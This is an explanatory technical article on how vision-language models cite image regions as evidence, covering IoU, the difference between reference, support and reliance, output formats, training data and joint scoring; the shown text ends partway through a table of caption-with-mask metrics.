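# Answers that point to image regions as evidence: building, scoring and testing them

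## What it means for an answer to point at part of an image

A vision-language model is a program that takes images and text as input and writes text. It can write a caption that describes a photograph in a sentence or two, or answer a question about the photograph, which is called visual question answering. Some of these models also mark the part of the image that a phrase or an answer goes with, so that a reader can check the words against it.

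The survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025) describes the parts of a design that most current models share. A vision encoder cuts the image into a grid of small patches, for example 14 by 14 pixels each, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A connector converts those lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the patches and words as one sequence and writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This design does not require the model to state a location or to use any particular patch.

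A region citation is a region of an image that a model gives as evidence for an answer or claim. For example, a user might ask for the name of a bakery in a photograph of a shopping street. The model answers "Rossi" and cites the bakery's sign, which reads ROSSI, by drawing a rectangle around it.

A region is any marked part of an image, commonly marked with a box or a mask. A box is a rectangle, specified by just the coordinates of two opposite corners. A mask is the exact set of pixels that belong to an object or area. A mask of the woman would follow the outline of her coat, while a box would also include some pavement.

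In phrase grounding, the system is given a phrase, such as "a woman in a red coat", and has to find the region it refers to. In grounded generation, the model also writes the text. It might write "a woman in a red coat walks past a bakery" and link "a woman in a red coat" to one region and "a bakery" to another.

### Intersection over union

Researchers judge whether a predicted box is right by comparing it with a box that a person drew. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose an annotator's box around the bakery sign runs from (100,100) to (300,300), in pixels, and the model's box runs from (150,100) to (350,300).

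- Each box is 200 pixels wide and 200 high, so each covers 40,000 pixels.
- They overlap from 150 to 300 horizontally and over the full height vertically, which makes 150 × 200 = 30,000 shared pixels.
- Together they cover 40,000 + 40,000 − 30,000 = 50,000 pixels. The subtraction stops the shared part from counting twice.
- IoU is 30,000 / 50,000 = 0.60.

Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not overlap score 0. Benchmarks commonly accept a box that scores 0.5 or higher, so this one passes. The score drops faster than you might expect. If the model's box moves another 50 pixels to the right, it still covers half the sign, but IoU falls to 20,000 / 60,000, or 0.33, and the box fails.

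The organisers of early object-detection contests deliberately chose a lenient threshold of 0.5 because people's boxes are imprecise too. For example, where to draw the edges around a person with arms and legs spread is partly subjective. In *ChildGaze* (2026), a dataset of children's collaborative behaviour, two annotators boxed body parts such as faces and hands in the same frames. Their 8,492 matched pairs of boxes had a mean IoU of 0.808. Only 85.1% of the pairs reached 0.5, so if one annotator's boxes had been scored as a model's predictions against the other's, about one in seven would have counted as a miss.

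Boxes with equal IoU can also differ in how useful they are to a reader. In *Humans disagree with the IoU for measuring object detector localization error*, Strafforello, Rajasekar and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 70 people, who preferred a box that was too large to one that was too small at IoU values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. That preference seems right for a region citation, since a box that is too small may cut off the first letter of a sign. Thin diagonal objects cause a different problem. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) illustrates how two nearly identical predictions can have very different boxes, one above the IoU threshold and one below. Most of each box is also empty background, so a mask fits such objects better.

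### Reference, support and reliance

IoU compares one region with another, and the answer itself never enters the calculation. When the model writes "Rossi" and boxes the sign, a reader could take the box to mean any of three things:

- Reference is the relation between a phrase and the region that shows the thing it names. Here, the box is on the bakery's sign.
- Support is the relation between a claim and a region whose content shows the claim to be true. Here, the letters in the box spell ROSSI.
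- Reliance is the relation between an answer and a region that the model used to produce it. Here, the model got the name by reading those letters.

Anyone with the photograph can check reference and support by looking at it. Checking reliance requires an intervention, such as hiding the sign and running the model again, because reliance is a fact about the model's computation. An answer can easily have some of these three properties without the others, as some invented answers about the same street show.

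| Answer | Cited region | Reference | Support | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The bakery's sign reads Rossi." | The sign; but the model recognised the chain from its shopfront | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| "The notice on the door reads OPEN." | The notice, which the model misread | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| "The sun is low." | The woman's long shadow; the sun is out of frame | Fails | Holds | Holds |
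| "The woman's coat is red." | Bare pavement, because the model wrote the wrong coordinates | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The last answer is true all the same. A correct answer is no guarantee of any of the three.

The case where a model recalls a shop's name instead of reading it is realistic, and it is the hardest to notice because everything the reader can see looks right. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement*, tested four models on logos that contain no lettering, and the models wrongly reported text on 53% to 66% of them. When shown only the golden arches, models gave "McDonald's" as visible text. A box around the arches would mark the right object but contain no word. If the sign did carry the name, the recalled answer would be true and the box would be correct, so the reader could not tell that the model had not read the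 sign.

Besides memory, a model can draw its answer from parts of the image outside the region. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *When VLMs Trust Context*, generated 781 scenes in which a sign carries a misspelled word, such as "ieopard", and the surroundings suggest the normal spelling. A red rectangle marked the sign, and the prompt asked for only the text inside it. The 15 models wrote the normal word instead in 8.45% to 58.51% of cases. When the researchers greyed out everything outside the rectangle, the rate for GPT-5.2 fell from 29.58% to 11.01%, so some of its answers had depended on the surroundings. Because the images deliberately set the sign against its surroundings, these are not everyday error rates. The user also supplied the box, but if a model can stray from a region it is given, a region it picks itself deserves no more trust. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports a starker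 case, in which models frequently still answered that an object was present after the experimenters had removed it from the image.

A region can fail to support an answer even when the model looks at it and reads it correctly. *Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (2026) gives the example of a boy in orange holding a blue umbrella and a woman in black holding a red one. Suppose the model is asked about the boy's umbrella, looks at the woman's, and answers "red". The region does show a red umbrella, and the answer did depend on it, but it is not evidence about the boy. If the question were about the woman, the same region would be good evidence, so support can't be judged without knowing which claim the region is meant to support. A test that hides the woman's umbrella would show that the answer depended on it, but not that the model had looked at the wrong person's umbrella.

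Some benchmark designers already separate errors in the answer from errors in the citation. *MMLongCite* (2025), where models cite whole images by number, has one category for correct answers with irrelevant citations and another for wrong answers that cite the correct evidence.

### From annotated captions to models that write boxes

Scoring reference on a large scale required captions whose phrases were already linked to image regions. *Flickr30k Entities* (Plummer, Wang and colleagues, 2015) supplied them for 31,783 photographs with five captions each. Crowd workers grouped the phrases that mention the same thing and drew 275,775 boxes. Of the 244,035 groups, 59.1% got one box, 20.0% got several ("two men") and 20.9% got none because there was no particular place to point at ("a trick", or a park that fills the whole scene). Anyone building a grounded captioner will encounter the same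 three cases.

The dataset came with a benchmark for phrase grounding, which Plummer and colleagues called phrase localization. The system receives a photograph and a caption that describes it accurately, and must find the box for each phrase. A box counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. Their best method got 50.89% of phrases right on the first attempt, while always picking the largest candidate region got 24%.

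Because the caption is accurate to begin with, this benchmark tests whether a system can match phrases to image regions, but not whether it can tell if the text is true. Plummer and colleagues themselves found that much better phrase grounding hardly improved their system's ability to choose the right caption for a photograph. In one case, it chose a caption about a man with a striped shirt and glasses, and correctly located a man, a striped shirt and glasses. The caption was wrong even though every phrase matched a region, because the shirt and glasses were not his.

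Many captioning models of the period used attention, which assigns a weight to each part of the image as the model writes each word. Papers printed these weights as heat maps over the photograph, which seemed to show the model at work. *Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2016) scored the maps by adding up the weight that fell inside the annotated box. With human captions as the text, the model scored 0.38, modestly better than the 0.32 for attention spread evenly over the image. Training on the boxes raised the score to 0.43.

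Ma, Kalantidis and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Generate Grounded Visual Captions without Localization Supervision*, gave a reason for the poor match. The recurrent networks in these captioners carry information forward from word to word, so the model can register the shovel early and write "shovel" later, while its attention is somewhere else. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *More Grounded Image Captioning by Distilling Image-Text Matching Model*, found that a leading captioner gave its highest weight to the right region for only 19.83% of object words. When they trained it further to raise CIDEr, a standard score for caption quality, CIDEr rose from 57.1 to 67.1, but a score for both naming an object and attending to it fell from 5.11 to 4.19. That second score is out of 100, but object classes that the captioner never names count as zero, which lowers the average. These researchers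 hoped to learn what the captioner was using, but they measured reference, because they scored attention against a box around the named object.

Today's models write regions into their output in one of several formats. The model in *GroundingPI* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) has 1,000 coordinate tokens in the same vocabulary as its words, so it produces a box much as it produces a phrase. It has 4 billion parameters and averages 73.68% across 34 grounding benchmarks, compared with 71.54% for OpenAI's larger, general-purpose GPT-6 Astra. *Vision-Language Grounding as Bidirectional Concept Correspondence* (2026) goes further in linking text to regions, with a model that outputs segments of text, masks in the image and the correspondences between them.

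These systems point far more accurately than the old captioners did, but their boxes are weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer. Attention weights at least took part in computing the word, whereas a written box is just more output. The model may produce the answer from a different part of the image, or from memory, and then correctly locate the sign as a separate step.

### What people want from region citations

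The simplest use of a box is to check the answer. A reader who wants to verify a shop's name in a crowded photograph doesn't have to search for the sign. Checking requires reference and support, but not reliance. If the box shows the sign and the sign reads ROSSI, the reader has confirmed the answer, however the model produced it.

Explanation is more demanding. A developer who wants to know why the model said "Rossi" needs to know whether it relied on the region it pointed to. If the bakery changes hands and puts up a new sign, a model that answers from memory of the chain instead of reading the sign will get the new name wrong. On today's photograph, it gives the same answer as a model that reads the sign, so the developer can't tell which kind they have from that answer alone.

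People also hope that region citations will reduce the number of errors models make, because a model that must give a location may be less likely to describe things that are not there. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit cite work that suggests this effect, but they also cite later research that found no causal link between training models to ground their text and a reduction in object hallucination, which is naming objects that the image does not contain.

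## Choosing how the model states a region, and training it to do so

Anyone building a grounded captioner has to decide what the model should write when it points. Take a photograph of the shopping street, 1,600 pixels wide and 1,200 high. The woman in the red coat fills the box from (960, 360) to (1168, 1080), and the bakery fills the box from (80, 60) to (880, 960). The same grounded sentence looks like this in five formats, with words standing in for the special tokens:

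- Coordinates as text: "a woman in a red coat (600, 300, 730, 900) walks past a bakery (50, 50, 550, 800)". The numbers are thousandths of the image's width and height.
- Location tokens: "a woman in a red coat (location 307, location 919) walks past a bakery (location 33, location 817)". Each location is a single token that stands for one cell of a grid.
- Mask markers: "a woman in a red coat (mask) walks past a bakery (mask)". A second network turns each marker into a mask.
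- Numbered regions: "a woman in a red coat (4) walks past a bakery (2)". Another program has already drawn these numbers on the photograph.
- A separate detector: "a woman in a red coat walks past a bakery". The model writes no regions, and a detector searches for the phrases afterwards.

### Coordinates as plain text

Most current general-purpose models write a box as ordinary digits, which requires no new tokens or second network. This is also precise. One thousandth of this photograph's width is 1.6 pixels, so rounding to the nearest thousandth moves an edge by at most 0.8 pixels.

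Developers have not settled on one order or unit for the four numbers. In *BOP-Refer*, Hodan, Bhat and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on finding everyday and industrial objects from a description. They asked each model family for coordinates in its documented convention. They found no documented convention for GPT, so they asked it for pixels.

| Model family | Order of the numbers | Unit | The woman's box |
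|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Gemma | top, left, bottom, right | thousandths | 300, 600, 900, 730 |
| Qwen3-VL and later | left, top, right, bottom | thousandths | 600, 300, 730, 900 |
| Claude, GPT | left, top, right, bottom | pixels | 960, 360, 1168, 1080 |

A program that reads Gemini's numbers in Qwen's order draws a wide, low strip across the street that has an IoU of 0.12 with the correct box. Conventions also change within a model family. Qwen3-VL uses the 0–1000 scale, but its predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL, did not (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

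Resizing causes a similar problem. Anthropic's service shrank images to about 1.15 million pixels before Claude Opus 4.6 received them, and the model gave its boxes in the coordinates of the shrunken image. The street photograph has 1.92 million pixels, so every coordinate would be 77% of its value in the original. Even if the model located the woman perfectly, a box drawn on the original without scaling it up would miss her entirely and land mostly on the bakery. Opus 4.7 and 5.5 return coordinates for the original image.

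All of these mistakes look like poor grounding, so it makes sense to rule them out before concluding that the model is at fault. *Think Before You Locate* (2026) demonstrates an easy check on medical images, where the test questions did not specify a unit. It scores the same answers twice, reading the numbers first as pixels and then as thousandths. For a small Qwen3.5 model, the mean IoU was 4.52% under one reading and 4.55% under the other, so the unit was not the problem. Hodan and colleagues found that a much larger Qwen3.5 model placed its boxes too far to the right on every dataset, by about 4% of the image width. They could not find the cause, and correcting the shift only raised the model's score from 3.8% to 8.6%.

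That score is average precision, which rewards finding all the objects with few false boxes, here averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The leading models do far better on it. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 72.6%, and the best open-weight model, Qwen3.8 Flash Next, scored 56.9%. Claude Opus rose from 1.3% in version 4.6 to 69.0% in version 5.5, so conclusions about pointing from even a year ago may no longer hold. (The reference boxes include hidden parts of objects, and only the GPT and Claude prompts asked for that, which may have cost the other families some points.)

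Scores also depend on the kind of image. *GroundAnything* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind GroundingPI, reports that a mid-sized Qwen3.5 model scored about 76 out of 100 on RefCOCOg, a benchmark of phrases that each describe one object in an everyday photograph. Crowded scenes are much harder for general-purpose open models. On Dense200, whose images average dozens of objects, Qwen3.8-27B scored 34.3, while GPT-6 Astra scored 65.0.

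Boxes written as plain text also usually come without a confidence score, so Hodan and colleagues had to rank each model's boxes in the order it wrote them. A builder who wants to suppress doubtful boxes needs another signal, such as the probabilities of the coordinate tokens, which not every service exposes.

### Location tokens

In *Kosmos-2*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2023) divided the image into 32 by 32 cells and added one token per cell to the model's vocabulary, 1,024 in all. Two of these tokens define a box, one for the cell that contains its top-left corner and one for the cell that contains its bottom-right corner. If you count the cells row by row from 0, the corners of the woman's box fall in cells 307 and 919. The two tokens come after the phrase they locate, as the address comes after the text in a web link.

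A box therefore takes only two location tokens and a few markers, but the grid is coarse. On the street photograph, a cell is 50 pixels wide and 37.5 high, and Kosmos-2 puts each corner at the centre of its cell. Even if the model picks both cells correctly, the IoU for the woman's box is only 0.88. A notice 36 pixels wide could have both corners in the same column of cells, giving it a box of zero width.

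Kosmos-2 found the right box for 78.7% of the phrases in Flickr30k Entities without training on that dataset. When Peng and colleagues counted up to ten boxes per phrase, this rose only to 80.1%. The same change raised the score of GLIP, a detector trained on the dataset, from 87.1% to 98.1%. Kosmos-2's boxes after the first rarely helped, whereas a detector returns a ranked list of boxes.

Some current open models still use coordinate tokens, but finer ones. GroundAnything and GroundingPI each have 1,000 of them, and GroundAnything writes four per box. In crowded scenes, GroundAnything uses 5.1 tokens per box, while the general-purpose model Seed1.5-VL uses 74.5. The coordinate format can't account for all of that difference, because four three-digit numbers with separators take fewer than twenty tokens even at one token per digit.

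The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit report signs that plain digits work better than special tokens, but note that an in-depth comparison is lacking. They suggest that a language model has already learned the order of numbers from text, while new tokens start out meaningless. Yu and colleagues found the opposite in their own model. Special tokens raised the average score by 1.43 points in the version that writes one token at a time, and by 5.68 points in a version that writes several in parallel. They also trained on a very large amount of grounding data, which gives the model time to learn what new tokens mean. Digits are probably the safer choice for someone adding regions to an existing model with a modest dataset.

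### A marker that becomes a mask

Mask markers suit objects that a box fits badly. In *GLaMM* (Rasheed, Maaz and colleagues, 2023), the model writes one special token after each phrase. A small projection maps the model's internal vector for that token to an input for a mask decoder, which also receives features from a second image encoder and outputs the mask. Both the second encoder and the decoder follow the design of SAM (Segment Anything), a model that outlines whatever object a user points to.

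This uses one token per region in the text, but the system has to run the extra encoder and decoder. The text doesn't record where the region is, so anyone who stores the output has to store the masks too. GLaMM's masks had a mean IoU of 65.6% on its own test set of grounded captions, but it recovered only 40.8% of the annotated objects with both an adequate mask and a matching phrase. It also had no obvious way to decline a request. When asked to segment something, it replied "Sure, it is" and wrote the marker, and this reply presupposes that the object is in the image.

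*GenSeg-R1* (2026) gets masks from a current open model without such a marker. A fine-tuned Qwen3-VL writes a box and two points inside the object, all on the 0–1000 scale, and an unmodified SAM 2 turns them into a mask. The second point helps with long objects and objects in several parts. If nothing matches the request, the model writes that there is no target. I expect most builders to prefer this design because the location stays readable in the text and they can replace the segmenter without retraining the language model. But SAM 2 outlines whatever the box and points indicate, so a misplaced box can produce a neat mask of the wrong person.

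### A choice among numbered regions

GPT-4V could describe an image well but was poor at writing coordinates. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V*, avoided coordinates. They ran a segmentation model, drew a number on each region it found, and gave GPT-4V the marked image. GPT-4V only had to name a number, and the program looked up its mask. On a small sample from RefCOCOg (177 objects in 100 images), GPT-4V found the right object 25.7% of the time with coordinates and 86.4% with marks.

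The outline is as precise as the segmentation model makes it, and the method needs no training. However, it requires an extra segmentation run for every image, and the model can choose only from the regions the segmenter finds. If the segmenter misses the notice on the door, the notice gets no number. When Yang and colleagues replaced the automatic masks with human-annotated ones, the mean IoU rose from 75.6% to 90.1%, so the automatic masks accounted for much of the remaining error.

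Marks can also mislead the model. When asked which mark was the person in one image, GPT-4V gave the number of the backpack on the person's upper body. Numbers are a poor choice of mark for a photograph of a price list, which already contains numbers, and a mark in the middle of the bakery's sign might cover letters the model has to read. The model must also be able to read the marks, which two open models of the time, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, could hardly do.

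Leading models now write accurate coordinates, so there is less reason to use marks for ordinary objects. Marks are still useful when a model reads well but points badly, or when a fixed list of candidates already exists.

### A separate detector after the answer

The last format leaves the answering model alone. Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds (2026), in *Atomic Visual Entailment*, built a system that judges whether an image supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it undecided. It works in this order:

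1. Two open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B, judge the statement under several prompts, which gives twelve candidate labels with written justifications.
2. A small classifier predicts the final label from the candidates' labels, scores and agreement. It receives neither the image nor the justifications.
3. The system picks a candidate that gave the same label and takes its justification.
4. A language model extracts a short phrase from the justification, such as "person on bicycle" where the statement mentioned a skater.
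5. Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts free text, boxes the phrase. The label stays as it was.

If the label is "undecided", the system draws no box, because no particular region shows that information is missing.

The final label was right for 80.3% of test statements. Where the extracted phrase matched an annotation in Flickr30k Entities, the top box was correct 83.7% of the time. That figure excludes the 17.9% of sampled cases that had no matching annotation. Vethiappan and colleagues acknowledge that the annotations mark the things that captions name. The figure is therefore a much better measure of whether the box shows what the phrase refers to than of whether it supports the label.

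A separate detector adds one more model to run, but it provides confidence scores and can be attached to any system that writes text. It typically fails on phrases that depend on context. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, Grounding DINO scored 60.6 on COCO, where the queries are plain object names, but about 50 on the longer descriptions in RefCOCOg. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 46.5 on COCO and about 75 on RefCOCOg. Training on such descriptions helps, and a version of Grounding DINO that was not zero-shot reached 86.1% accuracy on RefCOCOg in the comparison by Yang and colleagues. Detectors can also return no region at all. In *BOP-Refer*, this happened to a pipeline based on SAM 3 for 656 of 1,400 descriptions, although each had a target.

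### Region first, in between, or last

A language model computes each token from the image, the question and the tokens it has already written. The order of region and answer therefore determines which of them can affect the other. For the question about the bakery's name, the two basic orders split the probability of the whole output differently:

- Region first: P(region | image, question) × P(answer | region, image, question)
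- Answer first: P(answer | image, question) × P(region | answer, image, question)

If the model writes the region first, the coordinates of the sign are part of its input when it writes "Rossi", so they can influence the answer. If it writes the answer first, the region can still justify "Rossi" but comes too late to change it. *Atomic Visual Entailment* is the clearest case of answering first, because its detector starts only after the label is final.

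A region written before the answer can influence it, but may not have done so. A model may write the sign's box first and still give the name from memory. Many current models also reason at length before their visible reply, so they may have settled on an answer before writing the region, even if the region comes first in the reply. A box written after the answer cannot have influenced it, but may still accurately show where the model read the name. Order alone does not establish whether the model relied on the region.

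A grounded caption alternates between text and boxes, so each box comes after some words and before others. Kosmos-2 writes "a woman in a red coat", then the woman's box, then the rest of the sentence. The box can't correct "red", which is already written, but it can affect "walks past a bakery". MAIRA-2, a model for radiology reports, likewise ties boxes to individual findings as it writes. The order is slightly less strict in models that produce several tokens at once. One setting of GroundAnything fills in each group of four tokens in order of confidence, though it still completes the groups from left to right.

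A model can also state regions between reasoning steps, where each region can influence the steps after it. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit distinguish models rewarded for grounding these intermediate steps from models rewarded only for the region in the final solution. Some systems also feed an enlarged crop of the region back into the model, which lets the region affect the answer more directly.

If the model states the region before the answer, a wrong region can lead to a wrong answer. For example, if it boxes the neighbouring shop's sign and then reads from that box, it gives the wrong name. A bad box that comes after a correct answer doesn't change it, although it may make a reader doubt it. With Set-of-Mark, all the numbered candidates are in the image from the start and can influence the answer, but the number the model cites can do so only if it comes before the answer.

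### Where the training boxes come from

The most direct way to teach a model to point is to train it on phrases paired with boxes that people drew. This data is expensive, so the datasets are small. RefCOCOg, for example, has about 55,000 objects in 27,000 photographs. An audit cited by Hodan and colleagues also found labelling error rates of up to 24% in the RefCOCO family.

To get more data, Peng and colleagues built GrIT, a corpus of 91 million web images with 137 million boxes, none of them drawn by hand. Suppose the caption is "a woman in a red coat walks past a bakery". A parser extracts the noun phrases "a woman", "a red coat" and "a bakery", and the pipeline discards abstract nouns such as "time" and "love". GLIP then proposes a box for each phrase. The pipeline keeps the boxes with a confidence above 0.65 and discards the image if there are none. Finally, the parser extends "a woman"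 to "a woman in a red coat", and the pipeline assigns the box for "a woman" to the longer phrase.

That last step can introduce an error that no confidence threshold will filter out. GLIP searched for a woman, and its high confidence that it found one may be justified. But if there are two women in the street, the box may be around the one in black, and the training example then wrongly describes her as wearing a red coat.

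GranD, the corpus behind GLaMM, covers 11 million images with 810 million regions, each with a mask. Rasheed and colleagues ran several detectors and kept a box only if at least two other detectors had also found it. Other models added attributes and relationships, and a language model turned the resulting list into a caption. An automatic check then rejected captions that mentioned objects missing from the list. Requiring detectors to agree removes errors that only one of them makes, but not errors they share. The automatic check compares the caption with the list, not the image, so a caption can still pass if it mentions an object that is on the list but not in the image.

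Rasheed and colleagues call these labels noisy, and afterwards fine-tuned GLaMM on a smaller, better set of 214,000 examples. About 1,000 of those images had annotations that people had refined by hand. Without them, the CIDEr score for the captions fell from 43.5 to 37.9, and the share of objects recovered fell from 40.8% to 38.0%. That is a large effect for so few images, but part of the gain may come from learning the annotators' style, because the test set included images annotated in the same way.

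Automatic labelling is still standard practice. The Qwen3-VL pipeline used the previous model, Qwen2.5-VL, to propose objects in unlabelled images. Grounding DINO and Qwen2.5-VL then located the objects, and a filter removed low-confidence and inaccurate boxes. A mistake that Qwen2.5-VL makes with high confidence can therefore end up in Qwen3-VL's training data. Yu and colleagues also combined several labelling models but, as a precaution, did not treat an empty result as proof that an object was absent.

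### What the loss teaches, and how label errors get in

During training, a loss measures how far the model's output is from the label, and the training procedure adjusts the model to reduce the loss. Coordinates and location tokens use the same loss as words, which is −log p at each position, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The total loss is the sum over all word and region tokens.

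This loss ignores how far a wrong coordinate is from the correct one. Suppose the left edge of the woman's box is at 600 and the model gives the token for 600 a probability of 0.2. The loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61, however the other 0.8 is spread among the other tokens. Yet a box with its left edge at 601 would have an IoU of 0.99 with the correct box, while one with its left edge at 50 would have an IoU of 0.19. Writing coordinates digit by digit causes a related problem, because 599 shares no digit with 600 but 900 shares two. The model has to learn from many examples which numbers are close together. Some developers add a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards the overlap itself.

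Masks allow a loss that takes distance into account, so a nearly correct mask gets a small loss. GLaMM combines the usual loss on words with two losses on the mask. One checks each pixel separately, and the other, the Dice loss, measures overlap as 1 − 2 × shared area / (area of mask 1 + area of mask 2). For the two 40,000-pixel boxes in the IoU example, which share 30,000 pixels, the Dice loss is 1 − 60,000 / 80,000, or 0.25. The correction passes back through the decoder into the language model.

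All of these losses train the model to reproduce its labels, including the mistakes. If 20% of the labels for street scenes with two women mark the wrong woman at random, a well-trained model would give the wrong woman a probability of about 0.2, and it would still choose the right one if it always writes its most likely box. But if the labelling detector nearly always picks the larger figure, the model will learn to do the same, and more data of the same kind will make it reproduce this bias more closely. A builder should therefore check a sample of labels by type of scene instead of relying on one overall error rate.

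A threshold of 0.65 mostly keeps objects that the detector finds easily, so the model sees fewer examples of small or unusual things with boxes. Grounded captions also do little to prepare the model for objects that don't exist. The pipeline found a region for every phrase that comes before a box, so if the model later invents "a dog", it has had much more practice adding a box than leaving one out. An option to report that nothing matches, as in GroundAnything and *GenSeg-R1*, helps when a user asks for an object, but a captioner also needs examples in which its own phrase is wrong.

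### Training without boxes for the phrases

Before large, automatically built corpora existed, researchers tried to teach captioners to attend to the right region using captions alone. This is weak supervision, because captions describe what an image contains but not where. The captioners still chose among regions that a detector had proposed, so only the link from word to region was missing.

Ma, Kalantidis and colleagues trained a captioner in a cycle. The captioner wrote a sentence, a small extra layer located each word among the candidate regions, and the captioner then had to reconstruct the sentence from the located regions. The loss compared the reconstruction with the human caption. If the layer picked a patch of snow for "shovel", the word was harder to reconstruct and the loss went up. The extra layer was needed only in training, so the finished captioner ran at its usual speed.

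Zhou, Wang and colleagues used a second model to teach a captioner which regions to attend to. This teacher learned to judge whether a caption belonged to an image by comparing words with regions, and its training required only matching and non-matching pairs of images and captions. They then trained the captioner's attention to match the teacher's weights over regions for each noun, and later used the teacher's matching score as a reward.

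Both methods improved grounding without anyone drawing boxes for the phrases, but captions alone don't always show which region a phrase refers to. If shovels almost always appear with snow, a model can match "shovel" to the snow and rarely be penalised. Both methods also trained attention rather than written regions, so they don't directly teach a current model to output a box. Where a good detector exists, automatic boxes are now the simpler choice. Weak supervision is more attractive in specialised fields where detectors fail but images with descriptions are plentiful.

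### Matching the format to the purpose

| Purpose | Format | Order | Main thing to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let a reader verify a named object | Coordinates, as digits or single tokens | After each phrase | Number order, unit and image resizing |
| Give the region a chance to improve the answer | Coordinates | Before the answer or between reasoning steps | Wrong regions that cause wrong answers |
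| Outline thin or irregular objects | Box and points passed to a segmenter | After each phrase | Neat masks of the wrong object |
| Use a model that reads well but points badly | Numbered regions | Marks in the image from the start | Missed regions and marks that hide content |
| Add evidence without changing the answers | Separate detector | After the answer | Phrases that depend on context |
| Find out what the model relied on | Any | Any; order alone can't settle it | Whether the answer changes when the region is hidden |

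## Scoring the text and the regions together

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about street photographs and cites a region for each answer. It gets 80 answers and 60 regions right. The answer and region could both be right on anywhere from 40 to 60 questions, depending on how often the errors fall on the same questions. Separate scores for answers and regions therefore don't show how often a correct answer comes with a correct region.

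| Outcome | Errors overlap as little as possible | Errors overlap as much as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 40 | 60 |
| Only the answer right | 40 | 20 |
| Only the region right | 20 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 20 |

If 80 answers have the correct text but only 40 of those also point to the correct region, half of the correct answers point to the wrong place. If 60 also point to the correct region, that share falls to a quarter.

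A joint score gives credit only when the text and the region are both right:

J = (1/N) × Σ (tᵢ × rᵢ)

Here N is the number of items, tᵢ is 1 if the text of item i is right and 0 if not, and rᵢ is the same for its region. If T and R are the averages of tᵢ and rᵢ, J can't be higher than the smaller of them or lower than T + R − 1. Multiplying them (0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48) gives J only if text and region errors are unrelated, which is unlikely, since a blurred photograph makes both more common.

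J tests reference if the annotators boxed the things that phrases name, and support if they boxed the evidence for each answer, but it doesn't test reliance in either case.

Many benchmarks report only separate averages for the text and the regions. *VISA* (2024), where models answer questions from screenshots of documents, counts a box as correct at an IoU of 0.5. It counts an answer as correct if either the answer or the expected answer is a subsequence of the other and they differ by at most 20 characters. By that rule "not open" matches "open", so the text score needs as much care as the region score. *Chain of Evidence* (2026) uses a joint score for the choice of document image and the box, but scores the answer separately. Strict Attributed Accuracy for documents and RadFact for radiology reports combine text and regions.

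### F1-all and F1-loc

A caption names several things, so one verdict on the whole caption is too coarse. *Grounded Video Description* (2018) introduced two scores that work on object words, such as "woman" and "bakery". They start from five counts:

- A: object words in the model's caption
- B: object words in the reference caption, which a person wrote
- C: object words in the model's caption that are correct
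- D: object words in the reference caption that the model also produced
- E: correct object words whose box has an IoU above 0.5 with the annotator's box

Both scores combine precision (P), the share of the model's output that is right, with recall (R), the share of the reference that the model recovered. The formula is F1 = 2PR / (P + R). They differ in what they divide by:

- F1-all: P = E/A and R = E/B
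- F1-loc: P = E/C and R = E/D

Suppose the reference is "a woman in a red coat carries a bag past a bakery", and the model writes "a woman with a dog walks past a bakery". The image contains no dog. The model's box for the woman is right, but it puts the bakery's box on the shop next door.

- The model's object words are "woman", "dog" and "bakery", so A = 3.
- The reference has "woman", "coat", "bag" and "bakery", so B = 4.
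- "Woman" and "bakery" are in both captions, so C = 2 and D = 2.
- Only "woman" also has a correct box, so E = 1.
- For F1-all, P = 1/3 and R = 1/4, which gives 0.29.
- For F1-loc, P = 1/2 and R = 1/2, which gives 0.50.

F1-all is a joint score, because the invented dog, the missing coat and bag, and the misplaced box all lower it. Only the misplaced box lowers F1-loc. F1-loc is used because annotators rarely box everything in a scene, so a word that is missing from the reference may still be true. If the photograph did contain a dog that the reference left out, F1-all would penalise the model for mentioning it. *Relational Graph Learning for Grounded Video Description Generation* (2021) found correct details that were missing from the references, and added human ratings for that reason.

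Neither score checks adjectives or relationships. If the model had written "a woman in a black coat" and boxed the woman and the coat correctly, both words would have earned full credit.

Published values also look low because the original method averages over every object class in the dataset, including those the model never names. Ma and colleagues found that their captioners used only about 45% of the annotated object words, so the rest scored zero however good the boxes were. They therefore also calculated both scores per sentence. For a captioner trained with boxes, F1-loc was 22.8 out of 100 per class and 63.2 per sentence. Even when they gave it the annotated boxes with their correct labels as input, F1-all per class reached only 23.2. Per-class and per-sentence scores are not comparable, so a paper that reports "F1-all" should state which version it used.

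Despite these flaws, the scores pick up changes that caption scores miss. On the videos in *Grounded Video Description*, training with boxes raised F1-all from 3.70 to 7.11. METEOR, which scores a caption by matching its words to a reference and accepts related forms and synonyms, rose only from 10.9 to 11.2.

### Ranked boxes and captions with masks

Recall at k is the share of phrases for which at least one of the model's first k boxes is right. If a detector ranks the neighbouring shop's sign first and the bakery's sign second, the phrase "the bakery's sign" counts as a miss at k = 1 and a hit at k = 5. A product that draws one box should use recall at 1, because its reader never sees the second. Higher values of k help show whether a detector had the right box but ranked it too low.

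Captions with masks usually get several scores. Rasheed and colleagues used these for GLaMM:

| Measure | What it compares | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| METEOR and CIDEr | The caption with reference captions | Misplaced masks |
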